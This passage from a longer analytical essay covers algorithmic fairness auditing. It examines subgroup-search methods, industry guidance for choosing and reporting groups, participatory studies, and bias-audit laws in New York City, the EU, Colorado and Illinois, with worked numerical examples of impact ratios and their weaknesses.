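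Their other complaint is that standard methods handle small groups badly. If none of three people in a group has a high income, the observed rate is 0%, the same as for none of 100. Bayesian statistics treats the two cases differently. Starting from the assumption that every rate is equally likely, the best estimate after seeing *K* cases among *N* people is

(K + 1) / (N + 2)

This gives 20% for the group of three and about 1% for the group of 100. Machine-learning models usually merge small groups into larger ones, which improves accuracy on average but erases what is distinctive about the small groups. This loss falls mostly on minorities. In the census data, 37% of non-white people share their exact combination of characteristics with 25 people or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

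O'Neill and Costello's classifier predicts yes or no for each complete combination of attributes. It chooses these predictions so that the total number of yeses in every subgroup is statistically compatible with the data, and it makes no prediction where neither answer would be compatible. For example, if 50 of 100 people with the same combination have the outcome, predicting either yes or no for all of them is clearly wrong. The table shows how often other models' totals were incompatible with the data.

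| Dataset | Subgroups tested | Decision tree | Neural network | PMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 53,357 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| COMPAS | 6,247 | 14.4% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Bank marketing | 56,169 | 5.8% | 1.7% | 43.5% |

The new classifier scores zero by design. It was also more accurate on the people for whom it gave an answer; its accuracy on COMPAS was 77.6%, compared with 68.7% for the best alternative.

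But the classifier gave no answer for 50.4% of people in the census data, 9.6% in COMPAS and 11.3% in the bank data. Sending doubtful cases to a human is reasonable when they are one in ten, but a system that does so for half its cases is hardly automated. The accuracy figures come from the same data that the classifier used to choose its answers, while the other models had trained on only 80% of that data, so the figures don't show that the classifier would do better on new people. PMC's 43.5% is probably inflated too. O'Neill and Costello counted anyone with an above-average probability as a yes, and only about 12% of the bank's customers opened a deposit, so a customer with a 15% chance would count as a yes.

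The standard of compatibility is also very loose. No solution existed for the census data until the significance level fell to 0.0000001, compared with the usual 0.05. In one subgroup of 103 non-white married women in office jobs, 34 have a high income. Predicting any number of high earners from 2 to 67 counts as compatible, and the classifier predicts 10. A lender that relied on this classifier would overlook most of the women with high incomes, but the classifier would still pass the audit.

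The method also requires someone to choose groups. Before it can list every subgroup, someone has to turn each column into categories. O'Neill and Costello reduced race to white and non-white in the census data, so none of the 81,380 subgroups is specifically for Black or Asian people. Their point about small groups is sound, and anyone who runs a subgroup search should report how little evidence there is for the smallest ones. But MCGrad is the better answer to the complaint about short lists, because it searches widely and its developers tested it on new data.

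### From a gap to a claim

Suppose an auditor searches a welfare model's results and finds that single men in their thirties with two registered addresses are flagged far more often than other applicants. The auditor should first confirm the gap on new data, as with any test of many groups. Even a real gap may have an innocent explanation, since having two addresses could be a sound reason to check whether someone lives where they say they do.

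The city's obligation to the group depends on the kind of error. If the model overestimates these men's risk, the city should correct the predictions even if the men have no history of oppression and the law doesn't list them as a protected group, because nobody has a legitimate claim to benefit from a mistake about someone else. This makes multicalibration easier to justify than most bias mitigation, even when places or loans are limited and correcting the prediction for one person means refusing another.

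If the predictions are accurate and the group still does worse, the search can't help further. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare two such cases. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to match everyone else's would only mislead them. A community whose members repay fewer loans because past discrimination kept their salaries low may deserve preferential treatment, even though the predictions about them are just as accurate. The two gaps could be the same size, so to tell them apart, the developer needs to know how each arose and which theory of protection to apply. Neither is in the data that the algorithm searches.

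## Professional norms for choosing and reporting groups

A search can show where a model does worse, but people still have to decide which groups to test and correct for. Some of the most detailed guidance on that decision comes from Microsoft, whose product teams have to meet the requirements of its Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft (2022) has released the Standard publicly, along with a template and a guide for assessing a system's impact. Together with other guidance, these documents suggest that a careful team should:

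1. list everyone the system affects;
2. identify the groups among them that it could harm;
3. rank those groups and give reasons;
4. test groups that it did not select;
5. publish the results, including which groups it left out and why.

The documents give much better support for the first three steps than for the last two.

### From people to groups

Teams following Microsoft's guide start with people's roles. The prompts cover users, people the system makes decisions about, bystanders, and others with a close interest, such as family members. The worked example is HEROS, a hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay so that staff can allocate beds. The team lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately because predictions may be less accurate for emergencies. It leaves out past patients, whose anonymised records helped train the system, because the predictions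 can't affect them.

The team then considers demographic groups. Patients on low incomes may have had short hospital stays because they could not afford longer ones, so HEROS could predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. A team that relied on a legal list of protected groups might not have thought of income. But the guide treats differences in accuracy between demographic groups as irrelevant to HEROS, which seems hasty, because if members of one group arrive as emergencies more often, predictions for that group will be less accurate.

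The Standard requires teams to consider groups defined by a single attribute and by combinations of attributes, for each use and region. *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio and three colleagues, advises teams to look beyond legally protected groups, because the most relevant groups often depend on the context. It also has teams consult the people affected, including about whether they would prefer that the system not exist. The Standard recommends consulting members of groups the team has already identified, but this is unlikely to reveal groups the team has overlooked.

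If there is too little data on a group, the team may have to collect more. Barocas and colleagues describe the Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall. Only 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures in two existing image collections showed darker-skinned women, so the researchers built their own collection from the parliamentary websites of three African and three Nordic countries. Microsoft's Standard also requires teams to collect data where an identified group is poorly represented.

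### Ranking groups and giving reasons

Microsoft's impact-assessment template (2022) has a table for each of three kinds of harm: worse service, unequal allocation of resources, and stereotyping. In each table, the team enters the people affected, the demographic groups it is prioritizing, and how the system might affect each group. The tables have no column for groups the team considered and rejected. The team has to explain an omission only when it decides that one of the three kinds of harm does not apply.

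Most of the later requirements cover only the groups on the list. The team sets a maximum difference between these groups, tests the system, and reconsiders the design if the difference is too large. It must then tell customers about any remaining difference and any factor that justifies it, such as background noise in speech recognition.

This gives teams a reason to keep the list short. A team that identifies ten groups and misses its target for two must disclose both problems, but it would have none to disclose if it had identified only the other eight. Reviewers have to approve the assessment before development starts and could object to a short list, but the form doesn't record which groups the team rejected.

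Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations from exploratory ones, whose results are provisional. A confirmatory evaluation tests a stated hypothesis and is meant to give a conclusive answer, so it needs enough data on every group and has to account for other explanations. For example, a US government test found that face-recognition programs more often failed to match two photos of the same person when that person was Asian, but differences in the time between the photos may explain this. Confirmatory evaluations are usually practical for only a few groups. To limit the work without dropping groups from its list, a team could run confirmatory evaluations on its highest-ranked groups and exploratory ones on the rest.

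### Testing the groups that were not selected

The fairness checklist comes closest to requiring this step. Under it, teams should test the system with a diverse set of people and break down the results by group, even if it has met every fairness criterion, because the criteria may have missed something. After launch, they should watch for groups they did not expect to be affected.

If a team finds a possible harm that its criteria don't cover, it should revise the criteria or document why it can't. This norm doesn't require the team to explain its choice of groups, so a lender could list wrongful refusals as a covered harm while measuring them only by sex.

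Neither the checklist nor the Standard includes an instruction to compare results for unselected groups before and after a bias correction. This is a serious omission because several common methods consistently widen gaps on attributes they do not correct for. The comparison takes little work when the data already include those attributes.

### Which documents require a reason for leaving a group out

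A model card is a short public document that describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, wanted developers to list the factors likely to affect performance and the factors they tested, and to explain any difference between the two lists. For example, a developer who lists disability as relevant but has not tested for it should explain why. But the checklist mentions model cards only as one of several ways to document a system.

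The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it document the risks they will not or cannot measure. An untested group could count as such a risk, but the framework does not require organisations to give a reason for each group.

Two international bodies have also published technical standards on bias. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, says its standard 7003-2024 covers the choice of validation data, the limits within which developers have tested an algorithm, and ways to stop users from misinterpreting its results. A lender could reasonably treat an untested group as outside those limits. ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, describes TS 12791 as a set of techniques for treating unwanted bias throughout a system's life. A seller's summary, iTeh Standards'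 *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024), says the standard also covers identifying the people affected and what they need. None of these summaries mentions reasons for leaving out a group, though the full standards may do so.

| Guidance | Reason for including a group | Reason for leaving one out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Standard and template | Yes | Only if a whole kind of harm does not apply |
| Fairness checklist | General advice to justify assumptions | Only for harms that the criteria don't cover |
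| Barocas and colleagues | Yes, as part of documenting choices | Implied, since designers should explain trade-offs |
| Model cards | Yes | Yes, for factors that are relevant but untested |
| NIST framework | No specific requirement for groups | Requires a record of unmeasured risks |
| IEEE 7003-2024 (summary) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (summaries) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

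Model cards are the best of these for a group the developer did not select, but even they depend on the developer admitting that an untested factor is relevant.

Small groups need further rules, because a team can include them in the data and still hide them in the results. Simson and colleagues recommend showing the uncertainty, keeping small groups separate and documenting every merge. A useful note on a merge gives the original categories, the number of people in each and the reason for combining them. IBM's *Standards for protecting at-risk groups in AI bias auditing* requires only that an audit compare at least two classes for each protected characteristic. A comparison of white and non-white applicants could meet that requirement, even though it can hide differences among non-white groups.

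### When the people affected choose

Experts usually choose which groups to protect. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave this task to people with no training in AI. The participants examined a credit model trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features for each. They chose and ranked the features that mattered for judging whether the model's results were fair, then decided how to measure fairness for each. The sessions averaged nearly two hours.

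Fairness researchers who use this dataset often select age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The 26 participants in the analysis chose about six features each. Between them they selected every feature except the size of the loan.

| Feature | Participants who chose it, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Gender | 21 |
| Foreign worker | 21 |
| Age | 20 |
| Telephone (whether the applicant gave a number) | 15 |
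| Dependants | 12 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 |

The most useful result is that nearly half of the participants thought of people with dependants, a group much like the parents whom Amsterdam's analysts never examined.

The telephone result is harder to interpret. One participant called the use of phone numbers "just nonsense", and participants most often chose to measure fairness for this feature by checking that changing it would not change the decision. They seem to have been objecting to an irrelevant input more than asking to protect people without phones. A lender could meet that objection by removing the feature.

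Participants disagreed about priorities. Only 18 of the 26 put gender, age or foreign-worker status first, and ten changed their ranking after working through the measures. Four more participants rejected the premise because they thought a model was fair if it used the features that show whether someone can afford a loan. Luo and colleagues left these four out of the counts, so the figures understate the disagreement.

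None of the 26 chose equal selection rates as their measure, but under Microsoft's Standard, teams set a target for differences in selection rates when a system allocates resources such as credit. Experts and the public could agree on the groups and still disagree on whether the model treats those groups fairly.

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) used the same data in a study with 18 people, who described fairness in their own words and then turned their ideas into 47 testable criteria. Fifteen criteria applied a standard measure directly, and 13 of those concerned features that the law does not protect. For example, one participant wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of approval as other creditworthy applicants. Another wanted to protect people under 25 and over 65, whereas researchers who use these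 data usually protect only the young.

Participants in this study disagreed mainly about whether the model should see sensitive features at all. Nine thought it should not use certain features, while eight would allow some features in training as long as they had little or no influence on the result. One participant asked why anyone would collect data on gender or foreign workers, then conceded that it might be useful for statistics. Such statistics are important because leaving out sex often fails to close the gap between men and women, and a lender that never records sex can't measure the remaining gap.

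These studies show that affected people can suggest groups that experts miss, but they are weak evidence of what the public wants. The same team ran both studies, the samples were small and recruited partly through university channels, and most participants in the first study were under 30. Luo and colleagues also took gender from the column that Simson and colleagues had found inadequate, so the gender gaps that participants saw were unreliable. This doesn't undermine the participants' view that gender matters.

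The participants could also choose only from existing columns in the data, which do not record disability, religion or race. A lender that wants the public's help should ask people which groups to consider before showing them the data. It should then choose the correction method itself, because affected people may know who is at risk without knowing how a correction for one group affects others.

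### Whether the norms change what teams test

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. In 2023 they observed 15 meetings and working sessions and interviewed members of the governance team and data scientists. The governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules, but most data scientists thought these had little to do with their work.

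One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. One team filled them in after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied, which was too late to influence which groups the team tested.

The study covers only one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings. However, its findings fit what happened in the earlier workshops, where product teams neglected their evaluation plans between sessions.

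Nahar and colleagues then tried to get practitioners more interested by using a language model to write short, surprising stories about harms that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one story, software for scheduling lift repairs gives low priority to a rarely used lift, and the disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones. They also named five times as many new categories of harm.

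The lift story shows how a team could overlook disabled people because its product seems to have nothing to do with them. But the experiment counted the harms that people named, so it does not show whether they later tested more groups.

None of these studies shows that a checklist changes which groups a team tests. Researchers could test this directly by assigning some teams to use a checklist and others to work without one, then comparing which groups the teams evaluated. They would also need to check whether the model harmed the additional groups, since a team could lengthen its list with groups that are easy to measure.

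The wording of a form may also matter. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) combined several sets of guidance, including Microsoft's and NIST's, into 245 questions in *Responsible AI Question Bank*. They warn that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking and want people to support their answers with evidence. A team has to think harder to name three groups it left out and explain why than to answer "yes" when asked whether it considered all relevant groups.

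### A model disclosure

The lender and all the figures below are invented.

**Purpose.** The model recommends whether to approve personal loans of up to €10,000. A loan officer reviews every refusal.

**Choice of groups.** The lender listed groups with obvious legal or social claims, then asked 30 borrowers whom it had missed. They suggested parents.

The lender tested the model on 10,000 past borrowers who had repaid their loans. The table shows the percentage of them that the model would have refused, before and after a correction for income. The lender allows a gap of up to 4 percentage points.

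| Group | People | Wrongly refused, before → after | Everyone else, before → after | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 3,000 | 30% → 20% | 10% → 12% | Corrected for. This attribute had the largest gap. The remaining gap is still above the limit. |
| Low-income women | 1,600 | 33% → 24% | 13% → 13% | Measured only. The correction helped them less than low-income men, so the next version will address this gap first. |
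| Women | 4,800 | 17% → 15% | 15% → 14% | Measured only. The gap is within the limit. |
| Parents of children under 18 | 2,500 | 18% → 19% | 15% → 13% | Measured only. The correction pushed the gap above the limit, so the next version will also address it. |
| Under 25 | 800 | 19% → 17% | 16% → 14% | Measured only. The gap is within the limit. |
| Over 70 | 40 | 30% (±14) → 25% (±13) | 16% → 14% | Measured only. There are too few people for a conclusion. The lender kept them separate because a merger with people in their sixties could hide a problem. |
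| Disabled people | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not measurable. The lender has no records of disability and plans a voluntary survey. |
| Ethnic and religious minorities | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not measurable. The lender does not record ethnicity or religion and has no reliable way to estimate them. |

The test data include only people who received a loan, so the results do not cover applicants whom the lender refused or people who never applied.

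## What bias-audit laws make developers test

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish some bias-audit results by group and specifies the groups. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. If an employer uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion, an independent auditor must test the tool every year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

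### The impact ratio

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the city's rules for audits, defines the main measure as

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

The rules include an example of a tool that screens résumés. It selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and then for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex. The table shows three of the combinations and adds the gap and its 95% margin of error.

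| Category | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Points behind white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 | – |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 | 10 (±8) |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 | 11 (±24) |

Employers often compare the ratio with 0.8, because US federal guidelines generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a practice harms a group. The tool in the example fails this "four-fifths rule" for Native American women but passes it for Black men. But the evidence of a real gap is much stronger for Black men. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, that group's ratio would have been 0.90. The city requires employers to publish the number of applicants in each category, but not margins of error.

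The ratio can also look good when the tool rejects few people. If a tool selects 95% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.84, even though Black applicants are four times as likely to be rejected. The audit also measures only selection, so it doesn't show whether the tool treats equally qualified people alike.

Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, but the 20 highest scores belong to 16 men and four women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 1.00, so the audit shows no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure differences across the full range of scores.

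### Who is on the city's list

The law takes its categories from a form on which US employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers to the federal government. The list was easy to apply because many employers already used these categories, but it left out age, disability, religion and pregnancy, which other laws protect. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the narrow list partly to industry lobbying. Almost every audit they examined covered only the required categories.

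Under section 5-301(d) of the final rules, an auditor also "may exclude a category that represents less than 2% of the data" from the impact ratios. In the résumé example, that means any category with fewer than 52 people. The auditor could therefore exclude Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women, which would remove the only ratio below 0.8.

The summary must still give the auditor's reason for excluding the category, and the category's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio. The city's FAQ mentions the 2% limit but not these conditions, so an employer who reads only the FAQ could miss them.

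A ratio based on 17 people deserves distrust, but the cutoff for leaving out small groups should be a minimum number of people rather than a percentage. If a vendor combines data on a million applicants, the auditor may leave out a category of 19,000 people. In the city's second example, which has only 168 applicants, the auditor must calculate a ratio for four Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4% of the total, even though one man's score changes that category's rate by 25 percentage points.

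### Software that rejected older applicants

In 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant reportedly reapplied with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023. *Null Compliance* describes the case as the first over algorithmic hiring bias to be settled with the EEOC.

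An audit under Local Law 144 would probably have missed such a rule. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each group includes 50 people aged 55 to 59 and 50 aged 60 or over. The software rejects everyone the age rule covers and selects half of the other applicants.

| | Rejected for age | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 475 | 47.5% |
| Women | 100 | 450 | 45.0% |

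The impact ratio for women is 0.95, well above 0.8, even though nobody aged 60 or over can be selected. The audit shows a small difference between the sexes only because the age limit is lower for women, and with equal limits it would have shown none.

The law might not apply to software like this. It covers tools in which a computer at least partly decides which inputs matter or how much weight to give them. With a fixed age limit, the person who programmed it made that decision. Federal law against age discrimination applies either way, but someone has to notice the pattern before that law can be enforced.

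### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues' 116 audits date from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall, so requiring the combinations revealed differences that a comparison by sex would have missed. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection or scoring rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The other cases had no clear pattern.

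Missing data makes even the good results hard to trust. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several audits the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. The group's selection rate must then lie between

selected / (known + unknown) and (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

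where "selected" and "known" count the group's recorded members. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants recorded as Black, the most selected group has a rate of 50%, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. The audit reports a ratio of 0.90, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

On this calculation, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

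The law doesn't require auditors to publish the selection rate of people with missing data, but doing so could reduce the uncertainty. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 in the example, the range would narrow to 0.72 to 1.12. The city does not let auditors estimate race from other information, although US lenders do so using surnames and addresses.

When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as happened in about 16% of the audit reports. At least one auditor gave fictional applicants random scores, which cannot show applicants how the real tool treats people.

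Auditors can also combine data from several employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool. One selects 60% of men and 40% of women, while the other, with a different cut-off or different jobs, selects 40% of men and 60% of women. If both have the same number of applicants, half of them women, the combined audit shows a selection rate of 50% for both sexes. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by different employers, and often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it.

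The impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the standard of comparison.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use automated hiring tools and others can decide that the law doesn't cover theirs.

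The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer can use the same tool without an audit if it gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Applicants can't see these weights, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

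Publishing a bad result can also be riskier than publishing nothing. The law doesn't require an employer to change or stop using a tool that disadvantages a group, but the results could encourage a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. Employers with bad results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

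The city did little to correct this in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city checked 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These were possible breaches of the audit law, so they don't show that 17 tools discriminated.

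The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its information line never reached the responsible department. Job applicants were also unlikely to complain unless they knew that an employer had used a tool and that the law covered it. The city agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more technical staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Another city law, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would produce more complete audits, but they still would not have to cover age or disability.

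### The European duty to look for bias

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems, including most of those used for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and test data. They must look for biases likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

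The Act doesn't list the groups to test, and the other laws it refers to differ in which groups they protect. EU equality directives on employment cover sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services such as loans, the directives cover only sex and ethnic origin. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a much longer, open-ended list. A credit model's developer could argue that the directives require it to examine only sex and ethnic origin, while a critic could use the Charter to argue for testing disability or poverty too. Developers must choose a reading before regulators or courts have settled the question.

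Testing for bias by religion, ethnic origin or disability usually requires sensitive data, which EU privacy law restricts. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, delete it once it is no longer needed, and record why they needed it.

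This permission removes one legal obstacle to testing neglected groups, but companies still need to get the data from applicants, who may reasonably refuse. It also doesn't require a company to test for every attribute whose data it is allowed to use.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay the rules for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027 at the latest. It would also extend the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementation of the Act.

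Even when the duty applies, the public may see little of what developers find. The Act requires developers to keep technical records for regulators and, where appropriate, to tell customers how well a system works for particular groups. Unlike New York's law, it does not require a public table of results. So an applicant who suspects that a tool disadvantages older people may have no way to check whether the developer tested for age.

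### The US retreat from judging tools by their effects

New York's audits measure what US lawyers call disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court recognized this as a form of job discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and test scores that excluded many Black workers, without showing that either predicted job performance. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991. An employer can defend such a requirement by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

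In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact and to consider repealing or changing regulations that impose this kind of liability. In November 2025, the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact from its fair-lending rules. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive its funding.

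These changes reduce the pressure on developers to test for unintended bias. But a president can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal employment law. State laws also apply. Deliberate discrimination, such as a rule that rejects everyone over 60, remains illegal whatever the government's position on disparate impact.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It listed many attributes, including age, disability, religion and limited English proficiency, and also covered any others that state or federal law protects. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

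The department's first objection was that the law compelled discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarises the argument that a company has to consider race and sex when it adjusts its model if statistics alone can make it liable. When the number of jobs or university places is fixed, helping one group then means intentionally disadvantaging another.

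Some evidence supports this concern. Most correction methods in the benchmark experiments lowered the selection rate of the advantaged group, and a person who loses a place because of race or sex has a serious complaint. But a company can measure a gap without changing any decisions. It can also reduce some gaps by removing an irrelevant requirement or correcting inaccurate predictions, without giving anyone extra points for belonging to a group. So the objection is much stronger against separate cut-offs for men and women than against a duty to test.

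The department's second objection was to an exemption for using AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the law did not count as algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that this authorised unequal treatment in favour of some groups. The wording was narrower than that summary suggests, because the exemption applied when the sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law*.

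An employer could probably have relied on it to advertise a job to more disabled people, but it is much less clear that the employer could have used it to prefer disabled candidates when hiring. Supporters of asymmetric protection would see wider advertising as a reasonable response to past exclusion. Opponents can reply that a targeted advertisement also treats people differently because of their group, even if everyone may apply.

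Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect and before the courts had settled either objection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After a refusal, the company must explain the system's role and let the person correct wrong data or, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review.

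*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, objects that the replacement law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's impact. Supporters of the change considered the earlier law too complicated and expensive to follow. Individual explanations help someone whose income was recorded wrongly, but they are less useful for detecting bias against a group, because one rejected applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else. State discrimination law still applies, but the new AI law doesn't require companies to collect the evidence a discrimination claim might need.

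### A fixed list or an open duty

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law that since January 2026 has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. The law covers age (40 and over) and disability as well as race and sex. It doesn't require a bias audit, so an employer can be responsible for a discriminatory effect it has never measured. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices rather than audits, though courts may consider an employer's bias testing in a discrimination case.

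| Law | Groups | Testing required | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Every year | Published |
| EU AI Act | Not listed; depends on other EU law | Yes, for bias in the data | Available to regulators |
| Illinois | All those protected by state employment law | No | No requirement |
| Colorado from 2027 | Not listed in the AI law | No | No requirement |

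A fixed list limits several fairness-hacking tricks. A New York employer can't merge Asian and Black applicants to hide a low selection rate for one of them, or drop women from the audit after seeing the results. Anyone can check whether a required category is missing. Employers also have to publish the same measures, which makes their tools easier to compare. They could still manipulate the results through their choice of data.

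Bias-audit laws give developers a reason to concentrate on the groups the audit covers. A vendor that corrects its tool for race and sex could improve its published ratios while making the tool worse for groups the audit leaves out.

An open duty can cover those people, including groups that lawmakers did not consider. But it works only if developers think of these groups, have the necessary data and are willing to check. Amsterdam was free to choose which groups to test its welfare model on, and it still overlooked parents. An open duty also leaves more room for fairness hacking.

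A law could combine the two approaches by requiring results for a short list of groups, then requiring the developer to consider others and publish its reasons for any it leaves out. Regulators would need access to the data to check those reasons. The required list would prevent the developer from avoiding the most obvious comparisons, and the duty to consider others would give groups such as parents or people on low incomes a chance to be included.

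Age would be fairly easy to add to New York's list. The city could require results for fixed age bands, so that employers could not choose a convenient cut-off. Disability would be harder because the law limits what applicants can be asked about it. Auditors could use a voluntary survey that the employer can't link to individual applications, or test the tool with disabled volunteers.

The city should not simply add age and disability to the existing combinations. Even if each had only two categories, the 14 combinations of race and sex would become 56. The 2,571 applicants in the city's example would then average 46 per combination, which is below the 2% limit, so an auditor could leave most of the new combinations out. Separate results for age and disability would be more reliable, and auditors could add the combinations that have enough people or that applicants have complained about.
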